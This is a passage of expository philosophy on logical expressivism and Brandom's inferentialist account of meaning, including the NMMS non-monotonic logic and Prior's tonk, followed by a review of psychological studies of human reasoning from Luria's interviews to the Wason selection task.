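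Ginsborg admits that she can't rule out other explanations. The child may only be enjoying the prospect of an adult's approval, or she may have grasped the rule without being able to put it into words. Ginsborg replies that neither explanation shows how sorting and counting could teach a child anything. If the child needed the concept green before she could sort by colour, she couldn't acquire it by sorting. If her sorting were like the parrot's, getting better at it would not help her see what green things have in common. This is a good argument against both explanations if children do acquire some concepts in this way.

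Ginsborg adds this attitude to Jones's disposition to give the sum. If Jones forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57, she has failed to do what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and so she has made a mistake. Nobody else has to assess her answer for it to be a mistake, so the islander could make mistakes in the same sense.

Like Brandom, Ginsborg explains meaning in terms of what people ought to do, but she thinks these norms are natural, whereas he thinks people institute them. Her view also faces the finitude and error problems. In the 2011 paper she assumes that these have solutions, which she defends elsewhere. Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that her answer to the finitude problem is inadequate. He also thinks she is wrong to give up the idea that speakers' understanding of a word guides their use of it.

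Children's feelings of appropriateness could also conflict. Ginsborg imagines a second child who says "43" after "40" and feels just as sure that it fits. She argues that siding with the first child, who says "42", isn't arbitrary, because we can all see that 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't, and the mere possibility of a conflicting intuition doesn't undermine ours. Someone who shares the second child's intuition could say the same, and Ginsborg accepts that no neutral principle would settle the matter.

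Ginsborg distinguishes an answer that isn't appropriate from one that is a mistake. We can call the second child mistaken only if we also assume something further, such as that she is following the add-two rule or is disposed to find 42 appropriate. Wittgenstein's pupil naturally finds 1004 appropriate, so on this account his teacher can say that 1004 doesn't fit, but she may have no grounds for calling it a mistake. On Brandom's account she does, because the pupil is learning to respond to "add 2" as other people use it, and she can hold him to what the order requires even though he doesn't yet see it. This is an advantage of the social account, at least when someone is learning a rule that other people already follow.

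## How logic states the inferences people already accept

When Ruth inferred "it is a fish" from "it is a porpoise", Omar answered with a general statement, that porpoises are mammals. Speakers whose language had no "if", "not" or "all" could still make claims and refuse to let one another draw bad conclusions, but they could not say what was wrong with an inference. Logical expressivism is the view that logical words let speakers say this. It assumes that sentences like "it is a porpoise" have a meaning before anyone adds logical words, and that this meaning comes from how people reason with them.

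### Meaning as a role in inference

Sellars argued in "Inference and Meaning" that material inferences help give words their meaning, and Brandom built a general theory on this idea. In his 2018 lectures, Brandom says that the content of a claim is what can both serve as a reason and need one. On this view, a claim gets its meaning from the reasons, consequences and incompatibilities that scorekeepers track.

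The more familiar order of explanation starts from what words stand for. On this view, as Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) describes it, "it is a cat, so it is a mammal" is a good inference because the set of cats lies inside the set of mammals. An inferentialist can agree that one set lies inside the other, but denies that we can explain how "cat" came to stand for those animals without first describing how people reason with the word.

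Words connected only to other words would not be about anything. A driver says "the light is red" because she sees it, and brakes because of what she has concluded. Sellars called the step from seeing to saying a language-entry transition, and the step from a conclusion to an action a language-exit transition. Most readers think Brandom includes both in his theory of meaning. *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, a paper in *Synthese*, argues that including them would make the theory circular. To say which perceptual state entitles someone to say "the ball is red", we have to describe that state as seeing that the ball is red, which uses the meaning we were trying to explain.

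The paper avoids the circle by using only inferences between sentences, including sentences about observers. From "the ball is in front of Ruth", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good", one may infer "Ruth sees that the ball is red". But this approach makes it less clear why the sentences are about balls. The paper leaves that question to a separate theory of how words come to have their rules.

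### Whether two speakers can share a meaning

If inferences determine meaning, we need to know which ones do. Quine argued in 1951 that no principled line separates truths of meaning from other firmly held beliefs. If he is right, there is no principled way to say that "it is a cat, so it is a mammal" belongs to the meaning of "cat" and "it is a cat, so it will chase mice" doesn't. Pragmatists can hardly draw such a line if they count the step from rain to wet streets as a material inference. The result is holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its connections with most or all other words. Sellars accepted this consequence, writing that there is a sense in which nobody has any concept of the observable properties of physical objects without having all of them.

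The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that this has absurd results. If every inference involving a word contributes to the word's meaning, two people who disagree about any of those inferences mean different things by it. If Ruth thought porpoises were fish and Omar didn't, they would mean different things by "porpoise", so he wouldn't contradict her by saying that porpoises are mammals. It would also follow that no two people ever share a meaning, since any two people disagree about something.

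One reply is that Ruth's and Omar's meanings may be similar enough. Fodor and Lepore answer that measuring similarity requires something in common. To find that Ruth and Omar share nine-tenths of their inferences about porpoises, we have to recognise the same inference in both, and this seems to require that their words have the same meaning.

Brandom's better reply is that meaning depends on what follows from a claim, not on what the speaker thinks follows. When Ruth called the animal a porpoise, she took on the consequences of a shared word, as someone who signs a contract takes on clauses she hasn't read. She and Omar can therefore have different beliefs about porpoises and still be bound by the same norms for the word. Brandom adds that people can communicate without matching beliefs. Omar can report that Ruth claims, of that porpoise, that it is a fish. He can then use her remark in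 his own reasoning, although he would never have put it her way.

This reply works if both speakers are answerable to the same standard. But each keeps score by what he or she thinks follows from "porpoise", so the shared meaning may split again into one for each scorekeeper. The animal in the bay seems to be what keeps them talking about the same thing, and a critic can say that the account now uses reference to explain what inference was supposed to explain.

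### Adding "if" and "not" to a language

Suppose a community reasons well enough but has no logical words. We can describe its reasoning by writing Γ |~ A for "Γ is a reason for A", where Γ is any collection of premises. The relation covers material inferences, so "it is raining |~ the streets will be wet" may already hold. A collection of claims is incoherent if nobody can be entitled to all of them at once.

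Now the community adds a conditional, written →, and a negation, written ¬, with these rules:

- Γ, A |~ B exactly when Γ |~ A → B.
- Γ, A is incoherent exactly when Γ |~ ¬A.

People who accept the inference from rain to wet streets can now state it by saying "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". Others can then deny it or ask for a defence.

Brandom illustrates the benefit with an example from the English philosopher Michael Dummett. During the First World War, people called a man a "Boche" because he was German, and concluded that he was cruel because he was a Boche. Someone who used the word inferred "cruel" from "German" without making a claim that anyone could dispute. Once people can state that inference as "if he is German, he is cruel", they can easily see what is wrong with it.

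Topos Institute shows how the rules work with a cat. The community accepts the following:

| Claims accepted | Does "it has four legs" follow? | Are the claims coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cat | Yes | Yes |
| It is a cat; it lost a leg | No | Yes |
| It is a cat; it lost a leg; it has four legs | Yes, since it is one of the claims | No |

A consequence relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. This one isn't, because "it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat" but no longer follows when we add that the cat lost a leg.

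The community doesn't have to decide anything more about the new sentences. "If it is a cat, it has four legs" follows without any premises, because "it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat". The conditional doesn't follow from "it lost a leg", because being a cat that lost a leg is not a reason to conclude that it has four. And since the three claims in the last row are incoherent together, "it does not have four legs" follows from "it is a cat" and "it lost a leg".

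Incompatibilities are also defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat them. If someone adds that the cat was born with five legs, the claims in the last row become coherent again. Brandom says in his second Pufendorf lecture, *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (Lund University, 2025), that incompatibilities are in general no less defeasible than implications.

Revising the hidden premise to "cats have four legs unless they have lost one" still leaves out cats born with three, and there may be no way to list every exception. Adding "other things being equal" only indicates that there are unlisted exceptions. As Brandom points out, the Latin version of the phrase, "ceteris paribus", can't turn a defeasible reason into an indefeasible one.

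A better defence of the hidden premise relies on probability. Most cats have four legs and most cats that have lost a leg don't, and both claims are compatible with classical logic. This is probably the best account of many everyday inferences. Like Brandom's account, it allows one claim to support another without supporting it in all circumstances, but it treats the support as a fact about cats, whereas Brandom treats it as part of what "cat" means.

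### Why consequences of consequences can fail

In the early twentieth century, the logicians Alfred Tarski and Gerhard Gentzen gave similar conditions for a relation to count as logical consequence. Premises must be among their own consequences, a condition Brandom calls Containment. The relation must be monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a consequence. It must also be transitive, meaning that drawing conclusions from one's conclusions produces nothing that didn't already follow.

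Everyday reasons can also break the last condition. Brandom gives the example of a bird called Tweety in his lecture slides *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*. "Tweety is a penguin" is a reason for "Tweety is a bird", and "Tweety is a bird" is a reason for "Tweety flies", but "Tweety is a penguin" is not a reason for "Tweety flies".

One might settle for a weaker condition, cumulative transitivity. If A follows from some premises, and B follows from those premises together with A, then B follows from the premises alone. Tweety doesn't break this condition, because "Tweety flies" doesn't follow from "Tweety is a penguin and a bird". But Topos Institute points out that, on mild assumptions, even cumulative transitivity brings monotonicity back. The cat shows how:

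1. "It has four legs" follows from "it is a cat", "it has four legs" and "it lost a leg", by Containment.
2. So "if it lost a leg, it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat" and "it has four legs", by the rule for the conditional.
3. "It has four legs" follows from "it is a cat".
4. So "if it lost a leg, it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat", by cumulative transitivity.
5. So "it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat" and "it lost a leg", by the rule for the conditional.

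The community rejects the last line, so it must give up Containment, cumulative transitivity, or the rule for the conditional. Brandom gives up cumulative transitivity, and he has an independent reason for doing so. At a particle collider, physicists record their observations in a database and use a theory to draw predictions from them. When they observe something the theory predicted, they move it from the conclusions to the premises. This confirms the theory and may justify new predictions, so turning a conclusion into a premise can change what follows.

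Most people would probably object to the second step instead. Few English speakers would look at a cat with four legs and say "if it lost a leg, it has four legs". When we suppose that the cat lost a leg, we stop assuming that it has four, whereas Brandom's rule keeps every premise. His conditional may be a good device for stating inferences, but it doesn't quite match how English speakers use "if".

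### A logic for any pattern of reasons

Hlobil and Brandom (2025), in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, present a logic that a community could add to its language, whatever pattern its reasons have. Daniel Kaplan developed it from an earlier logic of Ulf Hlobil's. The book calls it NMMS, for "NonMonotonic MultiSuccedent", where "MultiSuccedent" means that it allows several conclusions at once. Γ |~ Δ now means that nobody can be entitled to accept everything in Γ while rejecting everything in Δ. A comma works like "and" before the sign and like "or" after it.

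Each logical word has one rule for when it occurs in a premise and another for when it occurs in a conclusion:

- Γ, ¬A |~ Δ exactly when Γ |~ A, Δ.
- Γ |~ ¬A, Δ exactly when Γ, A |~ Δ.
- Γ, A → B |~ Δ exactly when Γ |~ A, Δ and Γ, B |~ Δ and Γ, B |~ A, Δ.
- Γ |~ A → B, Δ exactly when Γ, A |~ B, Δ.
- Γ, A & B |~ Δ exactly when Γ, A, B |~ Δ.
- Γ |~ A & B, Δ exactly when Γ |~ A, Δ and Γ |~ B, Δ and Γ |~ A, B, Δ.
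- Γ, A ∨ B |~ Δ exactly when Γ, A |~ Δ and Γ, B |~ Δ and Γ, A, B |~ Δ.
- Γ |~ A ∨ B, Δ exactly when Γ |~ A, B, Δ.

Three of these rules have an extra condition that most textbooks leave out. Suppose either of two sleeping pills is safe alone, but the two together are dangerous. "She will be fine" follows from "she took the white pill" and also from "she took the blue pill". It shouldn't follow from "she took the white pill or the blue pill", because she may have taken both. The last condition in the rule for "or" blocks this inference. If reasons were monotonic, the condition would be unnecessary, because anything that followed from her taking one pill would also follow from her taking both.

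Some textbook rules introduce monotonicity unnoticed. Under one of Gentzen's rules, whatever follows from A also follows from "A and B". In the cat example, this rule would make "it has four legs" follow from "it is a cat and it lost a leg".

Suppose someone learns about the accident but refuses to give up the conditional. She then accepts "it is a cat", "it lost a leg" and "if it is a cat, it has four legs". In NMMS, these claims are incoherent together by the third rule, because the first two are already incoherent with "it has four legs". She has to drop the conditional or one of the other claims.

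Brandom claims three results for this logic. First, it can express any pattern of reasons. For any set of implications between sentences without logical words, one can compute an implication between logically complex sentences that holds exactly when all the implications in the set hold. The Lund University lecture attaches conditions to this, including one about whether repeating a premise matters. The claim certainly needs care, because under the rules above, "(if A, then B) and (if C, then D)" follows from no premises only if B follows from A, D follows from C, and A and C together imply B or D. With non-monotonic reasons, this third requirement goes beyond the two inferences a speaker would think she was stating.

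Second, NMMS is what logicians call conservative: it leaves the original inferences unchanged. Every rule reduces a question about a sentence with a logical word to questions about simpler sentences. Someone who keeps applying the rules eventually reaches sentences with no logical words, and then she consults the community's existing verdicts without altering them.

The third result is that NMMS is essentially classical logic. It gives exactly the classically valid inferences if the original reasons meet Tarski's and Gentzen's conditions and we count only the implications that hold whatever the non-logical words mean. Containment alone is enough for NMMS to include classical logic, because it ensures that nobody is entitled to both accept and reject the same claim. *Elenchus* (2026) calls this "the minimal coherence constraint". For example, "it is a cat" follows from "it is a cat". The second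 rule then gives |~ "it is a cat", "it is not a cat", and the last rule gives |~ "it is a cat or it is not a cat", which is the law of excluded middle.

So the purely logical part of the language is monotonic even when the rest isn't. Brandom therefore describes NMMS as a monotonic logic for stating non-monotonic reasons. He also adds a symbol to mark reasons that no further premise could defeat, such as "Pedro is a donkey, so Pedro is a mammal". Formal validity becomes a special case of good inference, since an inference is valid by logic alone if it holds in every community that respects Containment.

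This result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning leads only to classical logic. Intuitionists, who reject excluded middle, could object to allowing several conclusions at once, which the derivation above depends on. Brown (2026), in *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism*, notes that the book's semantics can also represent several other logics under different conditions on the original reasons.

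The semantics also answers part of another objection from Fodor and Lepore. They argue that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, but its inferential role doesn't depend on the inferential roles of its parts. For example, someone may think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that brown things or cows in general are. In the book's semantics, a sentence's content consists of its role as a premise and its role as a conclusion. Negation swaps the two, and similar operations give the content of sentences with "and", "or" and "if". Inferential roles therefore combine when people join sentences with logical words, but this doesn't help with "brown cow", which is not a logical combination of sentences.

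### Tonk

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior showed in 1960 why it matters that a new logical word leave old inferences alone. If rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning, he argued, we could introduce a word "tonk" with these two:

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

Suppose a new logical word, "tonk", has two rules: any statement A implies "A tonk B", and "A tonk B" implies B. Then "it is a cat" implies "it is a cat tonk the moon is made of cheese", which implies "the moon is made of cheese". Anyone who adopts the word can infer anything from anything. In 1962 the American logician Nuel Belnap proposed that a new logical word must be conservative, meaning that it must not allow new inferences between statements that don't contain it. Tonk breaks this requirement because it allows the inference from the cat to the moon, and neither of those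 statements contains "tonk".

Lund University's lecture gives an expressivist reason for Belnap's requirement. If logical words serve to state which inferences people already accept, adding them must not change those inferences, or the words would no longer do that job. Brandom applies the requirement only to logical words. The word "temperature", for example, was worth introducing because it let physicists draw new inferences about how liquids behave.

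Tonk is harmful only when people can chain its two rules together. Logicians such as Roy Cook and David Ripley have pointed out that it is harmless where consequence isn't transitive, and NMMS doesn't require transitivity. We could write NMMS-style rules for tonk that treat "A tonk B" as A when it is a conclusion and as B when it is a premise. These rules would leave every original inference unchanged, so requiring new rules to be conservative isn't enough to exclude tonk from Brandom's logic.

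An expressivist can exclude "tonk" for another reason. By its rules, "A tonk B" follows from itself only if A follows from B. "It is a cat tonk the moon is made of cheese" would therefore not follow from itself, and a speaker could be entitled to accept and reject it at the same time, so it wouldn't state anything.

### Whether practice can explain necessity

Frege would say that none of this explains why the laws of logic have to hold. Restall illustrates the worry in *Pragmatics (the seventh of twelve things I love about philosophical logic)* with the claim that either all the non-avian dinosaurs were extinct by 65 million years ago or not all of them were. This would have been true even if no creature had ever existed to reason about it, and it is hard to see how rules for a human practice could explain that.

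Restall answers by comparing logic with counting. People didn't have to start counting, but they had reasons to, such as making sure trades were fair. If someone promises three bags of grain for each of five sheep, she owes fifteen bags. The same rule applies to sheep she is only thinking of buying, so she can use it to plan. A practice that might never have existed can therefore have rules that apply in every case, including cases from before there were people.

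This answers the charge that a human practice can only have local rules, but it doesn't show that practice is the source of the necessity. Frege would say that three fives are fifteen whether or not anyone counts, and that this is why counting works. Martin (2022) makes a similar point about professional logicians in *The philosophy of logical practice*. A field of research can be a social enterprise even if the facts it discovers are not social constructions.

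A realist may ask whether modus ponens would have been invalid if our ancestors had corrected one another differently. A pragmatist can answer no, because if they had refused to infer B from A and "if A, then B", they would have meant something else by "if". Similarly, if people had always called legs "tails", cats would still have had the same number of tails. But this answer concedes a good deal to Frege, because it allows that practice determines which claim people make with a sentence, while something else may determine whether the claim is true.

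In *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) describes implication in two ways. In terms of practice, Γ implies A if nobody can be entitled to accept everything in Γ and reject A. In terms of the world, Γ implies A if no state of affairs that makes everything in Γ true can obtain together with one that makes A false. Hlobil proved that the two descriptions have the same structure, and Brandom concludes that people's norms and the world can share relations of implication. On this view, how things are doesn't depend on us, even though we describe it with concepts that get their content from our norms.

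The worldly description fits the inference from "it is a donkey" to "it is a mammal" better than the inference from "it is a cat" to "it has four legs". Every donkey is a mammal, but some cats have three legs. If "it is a cat" implies "it has four legs", then being a cat without four legs must count as impossible, even though being a cat without four legs after an accident counts as possible. Nobody ordinarily uses "impossible" this way. So the worldly description explains necessity best for inferences that nothing can defeat, which are the ones Frege cared about.

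### Why implication is not the same as reasoning

Suppose a man believes that the library is open on Mondays and that today is Monday. It follows that the library is open, but he walks there and finds the doors locked. Modus ponens doesn't require him to believe that the library is open, and he would do better to give up one of his beliefs. In 1984 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote that "there is no such thing as deductive inference". He concluded from such cases that implication, which is a relation between claims, is different from inference, which is something people do when they change their minds.

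Brandom accepts this distinction, though it seems to threaten a theory that derives logic from people's inferences. He says we use logical words to state relations of implication and incompatibility, which constrain reasoning without determining each step. The man cannot consistently accept both of his beliefs while rejecting their consequence, but he can choose which to revise. Ruth had the same kind of choice after Omar's challenge.

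Harman also thought it pointless to fill one's mind with trivial consequences of one's beliefs. Brandom adds that there may be no definite set of consequences to believe. If using a conclusion as a premise can change what else follows, the conclusions people reach may depend on the order in which they draw them.

Even the weaker norm has an awkward case. A careful historian believes every statement in her book, but also believes the book contains at least one mistake, since every book of that length does. By the rules of NMMS, her beliefs are incoherent together, yet she seems more reasonable than an author who thinks she has made no mistakes. Brandom could say that she is estimating how likely a mistake is, not asserting that there is one. This reply is plausible, but it means logical norms apply to what people assert outright and not to everything they reasonably believe.

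### The logic used to describe the logic

The rules of NMMS contain the words "and" and "exactly when", and Hlobil and Brandom prove their results with ordinary mathematics. Brown's reconstruction likewise starts from sets of sentences and the sets one can form from them. A critic can object that a theory can't show that logic comes from practice if it uses classical reasoning throughout.

The objection isn't a serious problem for explanatory priority. A linguist can use subordinate clauses to describe a language that has none, without implying that its speakers secretly use them. Likewise, a philosopher can use "exactly when" to describe people who have no such phrase. Carroll's regress already shows that nobody can explain inference to someone who doesn't infer. But the objection does matter if someone uses the results to justify classical logic, because an intuitionist need not accept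 a proof that relies on principles she rejects.

The mathematics also assumes that the community's reasons form a definite set, so that every possible implication is either in it or not. A real community has considered only a tiny fraction of these implications. Kibble (2020), in *From Discursive Practice to Logic*, reports a related objection by Bernhard Weiss to Brandom's earlier formal work. Speakers may be unable to decide which sets of claims are incompatible until they have logical words to help them. Adding the words would then settle questions that the practice had left open. The skaddition problem also applies here, because the inferences people have actually accepted fit many different sets. NMMS, which shows how to state a community's reasons once they are settled, doesn't explain what settles them.

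### Whether people really talk this way

Kibble argues that the programme misdescribes real dialogue. Brandom identifies formal inferences by checking whether they still hold when their non-logical words are replaced. When Kibble tries this on English, many promising inferences fail. "Joyce is an Irish author and a father" supports "Joyce is an Irish father", but "Joyce is a brilliant writer and a father" doesn't support "Joyce is a brilliant father". If all horses are animals, horse tails are animal tails, but horse boxes aren't animal boxes.

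Words like "and" and "or" also convey more than logicians' symbols do. "Annie married Peter and had a baby" suggests a different order of events from "Annie had a baby and married Peter". A child whose father says "you may go to the movies or you may go to the circus" may conclude that the movies are allowed, though in logic neither half follows from an "or" sentence.

The examples with "brilliant" and "horse boxes" show less than Kibble thinks. They depend on how adjectives and compound nouns work, and "Joyce is a father" still follows in both cases. The examples with "and" and "or" are better evidence that the English words don't have one fixed logical role. Brandom can reply that his theory is about what words like these let speakers say, and that speakers can use "and" in a strictly logical way when they need to. But then logicians have selected and tidied up one use of the word, and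 it is less clear that they simply found it in everyday speech.

Kibble also doubts that people without logical words could recognise an inference. If the bank employee says, without the word "so", that he is going to work and will wear a tie, he may be giving a reason or just adding detail. Kibble cites research in which trained annotators often disagreed about which of the two a passage was doing. Asking the man why he is wearing a tie could settle the matter, but speakers whose language consists only of assertions cannot ask. Brandom has since accepted that they also need a way to challenge claims, which seems to answer much of the objection.

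The conditional itself is harder to explain. Someone who says "it is raining, so the streets will be wet" is committed to both claims, but saying "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" doesn't commit them to either. Kibble thinks that speakers who only make assertions have no practice of considering situations that may not be real. He suggests that conditionals grew out of instructions. An instruction describes something that hasn't happened yet, so speakers who give instructions already think about what would happen if somebody followed them. For a collection of English sentences used to study entailment, researchers asked a volunteer to write something that followed from "Get individuals to invest their time and the funding will follow". The volunteer's sentence began "If individuals will invest their time".

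This is a plausible addition to Brandom's account and leaves most of it intact, since instructions are also part of a social practice. As Kibble says, nobody can observe a language before and after it acquires logical words, so neither account is easy to test. He quotes Brandom's admission that people may change their practice once logical words let them talk about it, as the speakers who stopped saying "Boche" did. Present-day practice is therefore partly a product of logic. This doesn't make the logical words non-conservative, because people changed their inferences only after stating them.

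### What kind of priority is left

Despite these objections, the social practice of giving reasons still comes before formal logic in the order of explanation. People have to treat some claims as reasons for others before logical words can be useful to them, and NMMS shows in detail how those words could be added to almost any pattern of reasons.

A narrower form of constitutive priority is still plausible. Practice plausibly gives "if" and "not" their meanings, since nothing else connects those sounds with those roles. Constitutive priority is also plausible for defeasible inferences like the one about rain, if they belong to the meanings of words at all. But logical expressivism does not show that, once words have their meanings, practice makes it true that the dinosaurs either were or were not extinct. Restall's comparison with counting leaves that question open, and Brandom's view that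 the world also has relations of implication gives a pragmatist a reason not to make that claim.

Logical expressivism does not support authority priority. People state an inference so that others can challenge it, and if everybody's acceptance were enough to make an inference good, there would be little point in challenging one that everybody already accepted.

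## What studies of human reasoning show

Psychologists and historians can investigate whether people came to reason formally by adding logical words to an existing practice of giving reasons. Their evidence bears on explanatory priority, the claim that practice explains our grasp of logic. This claim is stronger if people have to learn a particular practice before they can reason formally, however well they reason about other things, and weaker if infants or animals draw logical inferences before they can give or ask for reasons.

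### White bears in Uzbekistan

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes interviews that he and his colleagues held in the early 1930s in the villages and nomad camps of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The government was setting up schools and collective farms there, and these changes had affected the five groups in the study to different degrees. Illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves were the least affected. The other groups were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who could often barely read, and women at a teachers' school.

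The interviewers talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires before gradually introducing problems that resembled local riddles. In one, they said that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were. A 37-year-old villager answered that there were different sorts of bears. When he heard the problem again, he said that he had seen a black bear and never any other. When the interviewer asked what the words of the problem implied, he said that only someone who had been there could answer. A young Uzbek who was listening said that, going by the words, the bears there were white, but the older man didn't change his mind.

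Many of the unschooled villagers Luria studied could not even repeat a syllogism as a connected argument. One villager heard that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, then repeated this as two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold rusts. People with some education gave the expected answers at once. Luria thought the unschooled villagers reasoned very well about things they knew. But they distrusted premises from outside their own experience and took general statements as reports of particular cases, so they heard three separate remarks instead of an argument.

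The villager's refusal looks logical, though. In *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?*, Dolinina (1998) reports that Moore, a critic of Luria, spelled out the reasoning behind it. If the man could tell, he would have seen; he hasn't seen; so he can't tell. This is modus tollens, a formally valid argument of the form "if P, then Q; not Q; so not P", and the villager was using it to explain why he would not take part in another formally valid argument.

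Luria also had a problem about cotton, which he gives in two wordings. In one of them, cotton grows well where it is hot and dry, and England is cold and damp. It doesn't follow that cotton can't grow in England, so someone who replied that it depends on the soil would have made no mistake in logic. (The 37-year-old heard a stricter version, in which cotton grows *only* where it is hot and dry.)

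The setting may also have influenced the peasants' answers. Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021) write that Luria did his work during a rapid and forced collectivisation. A peasant questioned by educated strangers might well have hesitated to vouch for things he had never seen. The same researchers tested another of Luria's claims, that illiterate people don't see visual illusions, on 161 people in Chennai and found no effect of literacy.

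The refusals have been replicated more consistently than the illusions. Later researchers found the same pattern in several countries, but also found ways to change it. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling were more willing to reason from unfamiliar premises when these were presented as facts about a distant planet. *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms* (Hawkins, Pea and colleagues, 1984) reported that 4- and 5-year-olds could solve verbal syllogisms, some of them about invented creatures, under the right conditions.

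So unschooled people can probably deduce, but they seem to lack the habit of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of argument and answering only from those. Dolinina favours a similar explanation, in which the syllogism is a genre with its own conventions, like the riddle or the folktale. Schoolchildren learn not to check a syllogism's premises against the world.

She also quotes a problem from the American psychologist Sylvia Scribner: all people who own houses pay a house tax, and Boima doesn't pay it. Does he own a house? Some people answer that he does but has no money to pay the tax. They treat "all people who own houses pay" as we treat "cats have four legs", as a generalisation that further facts can defeat. People also learn to hear "all" as allowing no exceptions, as logicians and schoolteachers expect, though this seems to be the less natural way to hear it.

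### Literacy without schools

Luria's groups differed in literacy, schooling and work all at once, so we can't tell from his interviews which of these differences changed people's answers. Scribner and her colleague Michael Cole found a better test among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read and write it. These men learned the script from one another, without going to school, and used it for letters, business ledgers and records of the gifts guests brought to funerals. If writing itself teaches people to reason from words alone, they should have reasoned better than neighbours who couldn't read.

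*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports the results of questionnaires and tests given to more than 700 Vai adults. People with more years of schooling did better. But those who could read the Vai script did not differ significantly from those who couldn't read at all on any measure, including sorting objects and verbal reasoning. In a second round of tests, people who knew the script did slightly better on a few tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Spinuzzi (2018), in notes on Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, records the same conclusion about logic. He also records that living in a town was the only factor consistently associated with sorting objects by category, so school is not the only institution that changes how people answer such questions.

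Scribner and Cole suggest that school gives pupils a lot of practice in treating each problem as an instance of a general type. This fits the pragmatist account well, since taking part in an activity with its own standards made a difference, and a skill such as reading did not. But nobody assigned the Vai to schools at random, and families who sent a child to school may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. It is also possible that schooling mainly makes people good at the sort of test psychologists set.

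Even educated people can still reason from experience, as the villagers did. Dolinina describes Russian experiments on fourteen educated adults, whom doctors tested after electroshock had temporarily suppressed one side of the brain. Before the electroshock, twelve of them mostly reasoned from the premises. She concludes that this kind of reasoning depends on the left hemisphere, and that the right hemisphere still reasons from experience. Fourteen people are too few to establish where in the brain each kind of reasoning happens, but the idea that educated adults can reason in both ways is plausible without the neurological evidence.

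### Four cards

University students also do badly at formal reasoning when the problem has no familiar content. In the 1960s the English psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They must then say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

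The E could refute the rule, because it might have an odd number on the back, and so could the 7, because it might have a vowel. The K is irrelevant, and the 4 can't refute the rule, since the rule doesn't say that only vowels go with even numbers. In 1970 Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the results of four experiments, and only 5 of 128 people had chosen just the E and the 7. Most chose the E and the 4, or the E alone.

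In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for four people in a bar and showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". Of the 40 students, 29 chose the right cards, the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although none of them solved the abstract version of the task.

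If people applied a formal rule for "if", both versions should be about equally hard. The pragmatist can say that the students already knew how to catch people breaking a rule, and that this ability doesn't carry over to letters and numbers. Griggs and Cox thought the students were drawing on memories of bars and drinking laws. Such memories can't be the full explanation, because in 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak found a similar improvement with a rule that had almost no content: if one is to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. Knowing what a permission is seems to be enough to produce the improvement.

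The two versions also set different tasks. With the letters and numbers, the students have to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar, they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, and a 16-year-old with a beer doesn't make the law false. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choices in the abstract task are reasonable if people treat it as a test of a hypothesis. To find out whether ravens are black, people would check ravens, and perhaps some black things, but not every white shoe. The selection task is therefore weaker evidence for the pragmatist account than it first appears. It shows that people don't automatically read "if" as logicians do, but not that a shared practice explains what they do instead.

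Instruction in logic helps less than one would expect if people learned formal reasoning simply by being taught it. In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues tested students before and after a semester's course in logic, and the course hardly improved their performance on the selection task. Discussion helped much more. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract version of the task to students working alone and to groups of five or six. The right answer was found by 9 per cent of the individuals and 75 per cent of the groups.

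Many of the groups must have reached the answer by arguing, rather than by having a single student who saw it and convinced the others. If 9 per cent of students can solve the task alone, only about four groups in ten would contain such a student.

### A debate between a prover and a sceptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes gives a historical account of deduction that would explain why arguing helps. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she asks why anyone came to want valid arguments, when in everyday life it is nearly always enough for the premises to make the conclusion likely.

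She answers that deduction began as a debate between two people, whom she calls Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then tries to lead him step by step to a conclusion. Skeptic may ask why a step follows or produce a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Suppose Skeptic grants that cotton grows only in hot, dry places and that England is cold and damp, and Prover concludes that no cotton grows in England. Skeptic can point out that an English greenhouse may be hot and dry. Prover then has to restrict both the premises and the conclusion to plants grown outdoors, after which Skeptic has no answer. An opponent who knows of a counterexample can defeat a step that is only probable, so a good debater has a reason to look for necessary steps, which have no counterexamples.

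The debate also explains other features of proofs. Skeptic can grant a premise without believing it, which the villager would not do with the bears. Because Skeptic can ask why a step follows, Prover does better to take small steps than to jump to the conclusion. The two are opponents but also have to cooperate. Carroll's Tortoise is a Skeptic who has stopped cooperating, since he refuses a step without offering a counterexample or a real question.

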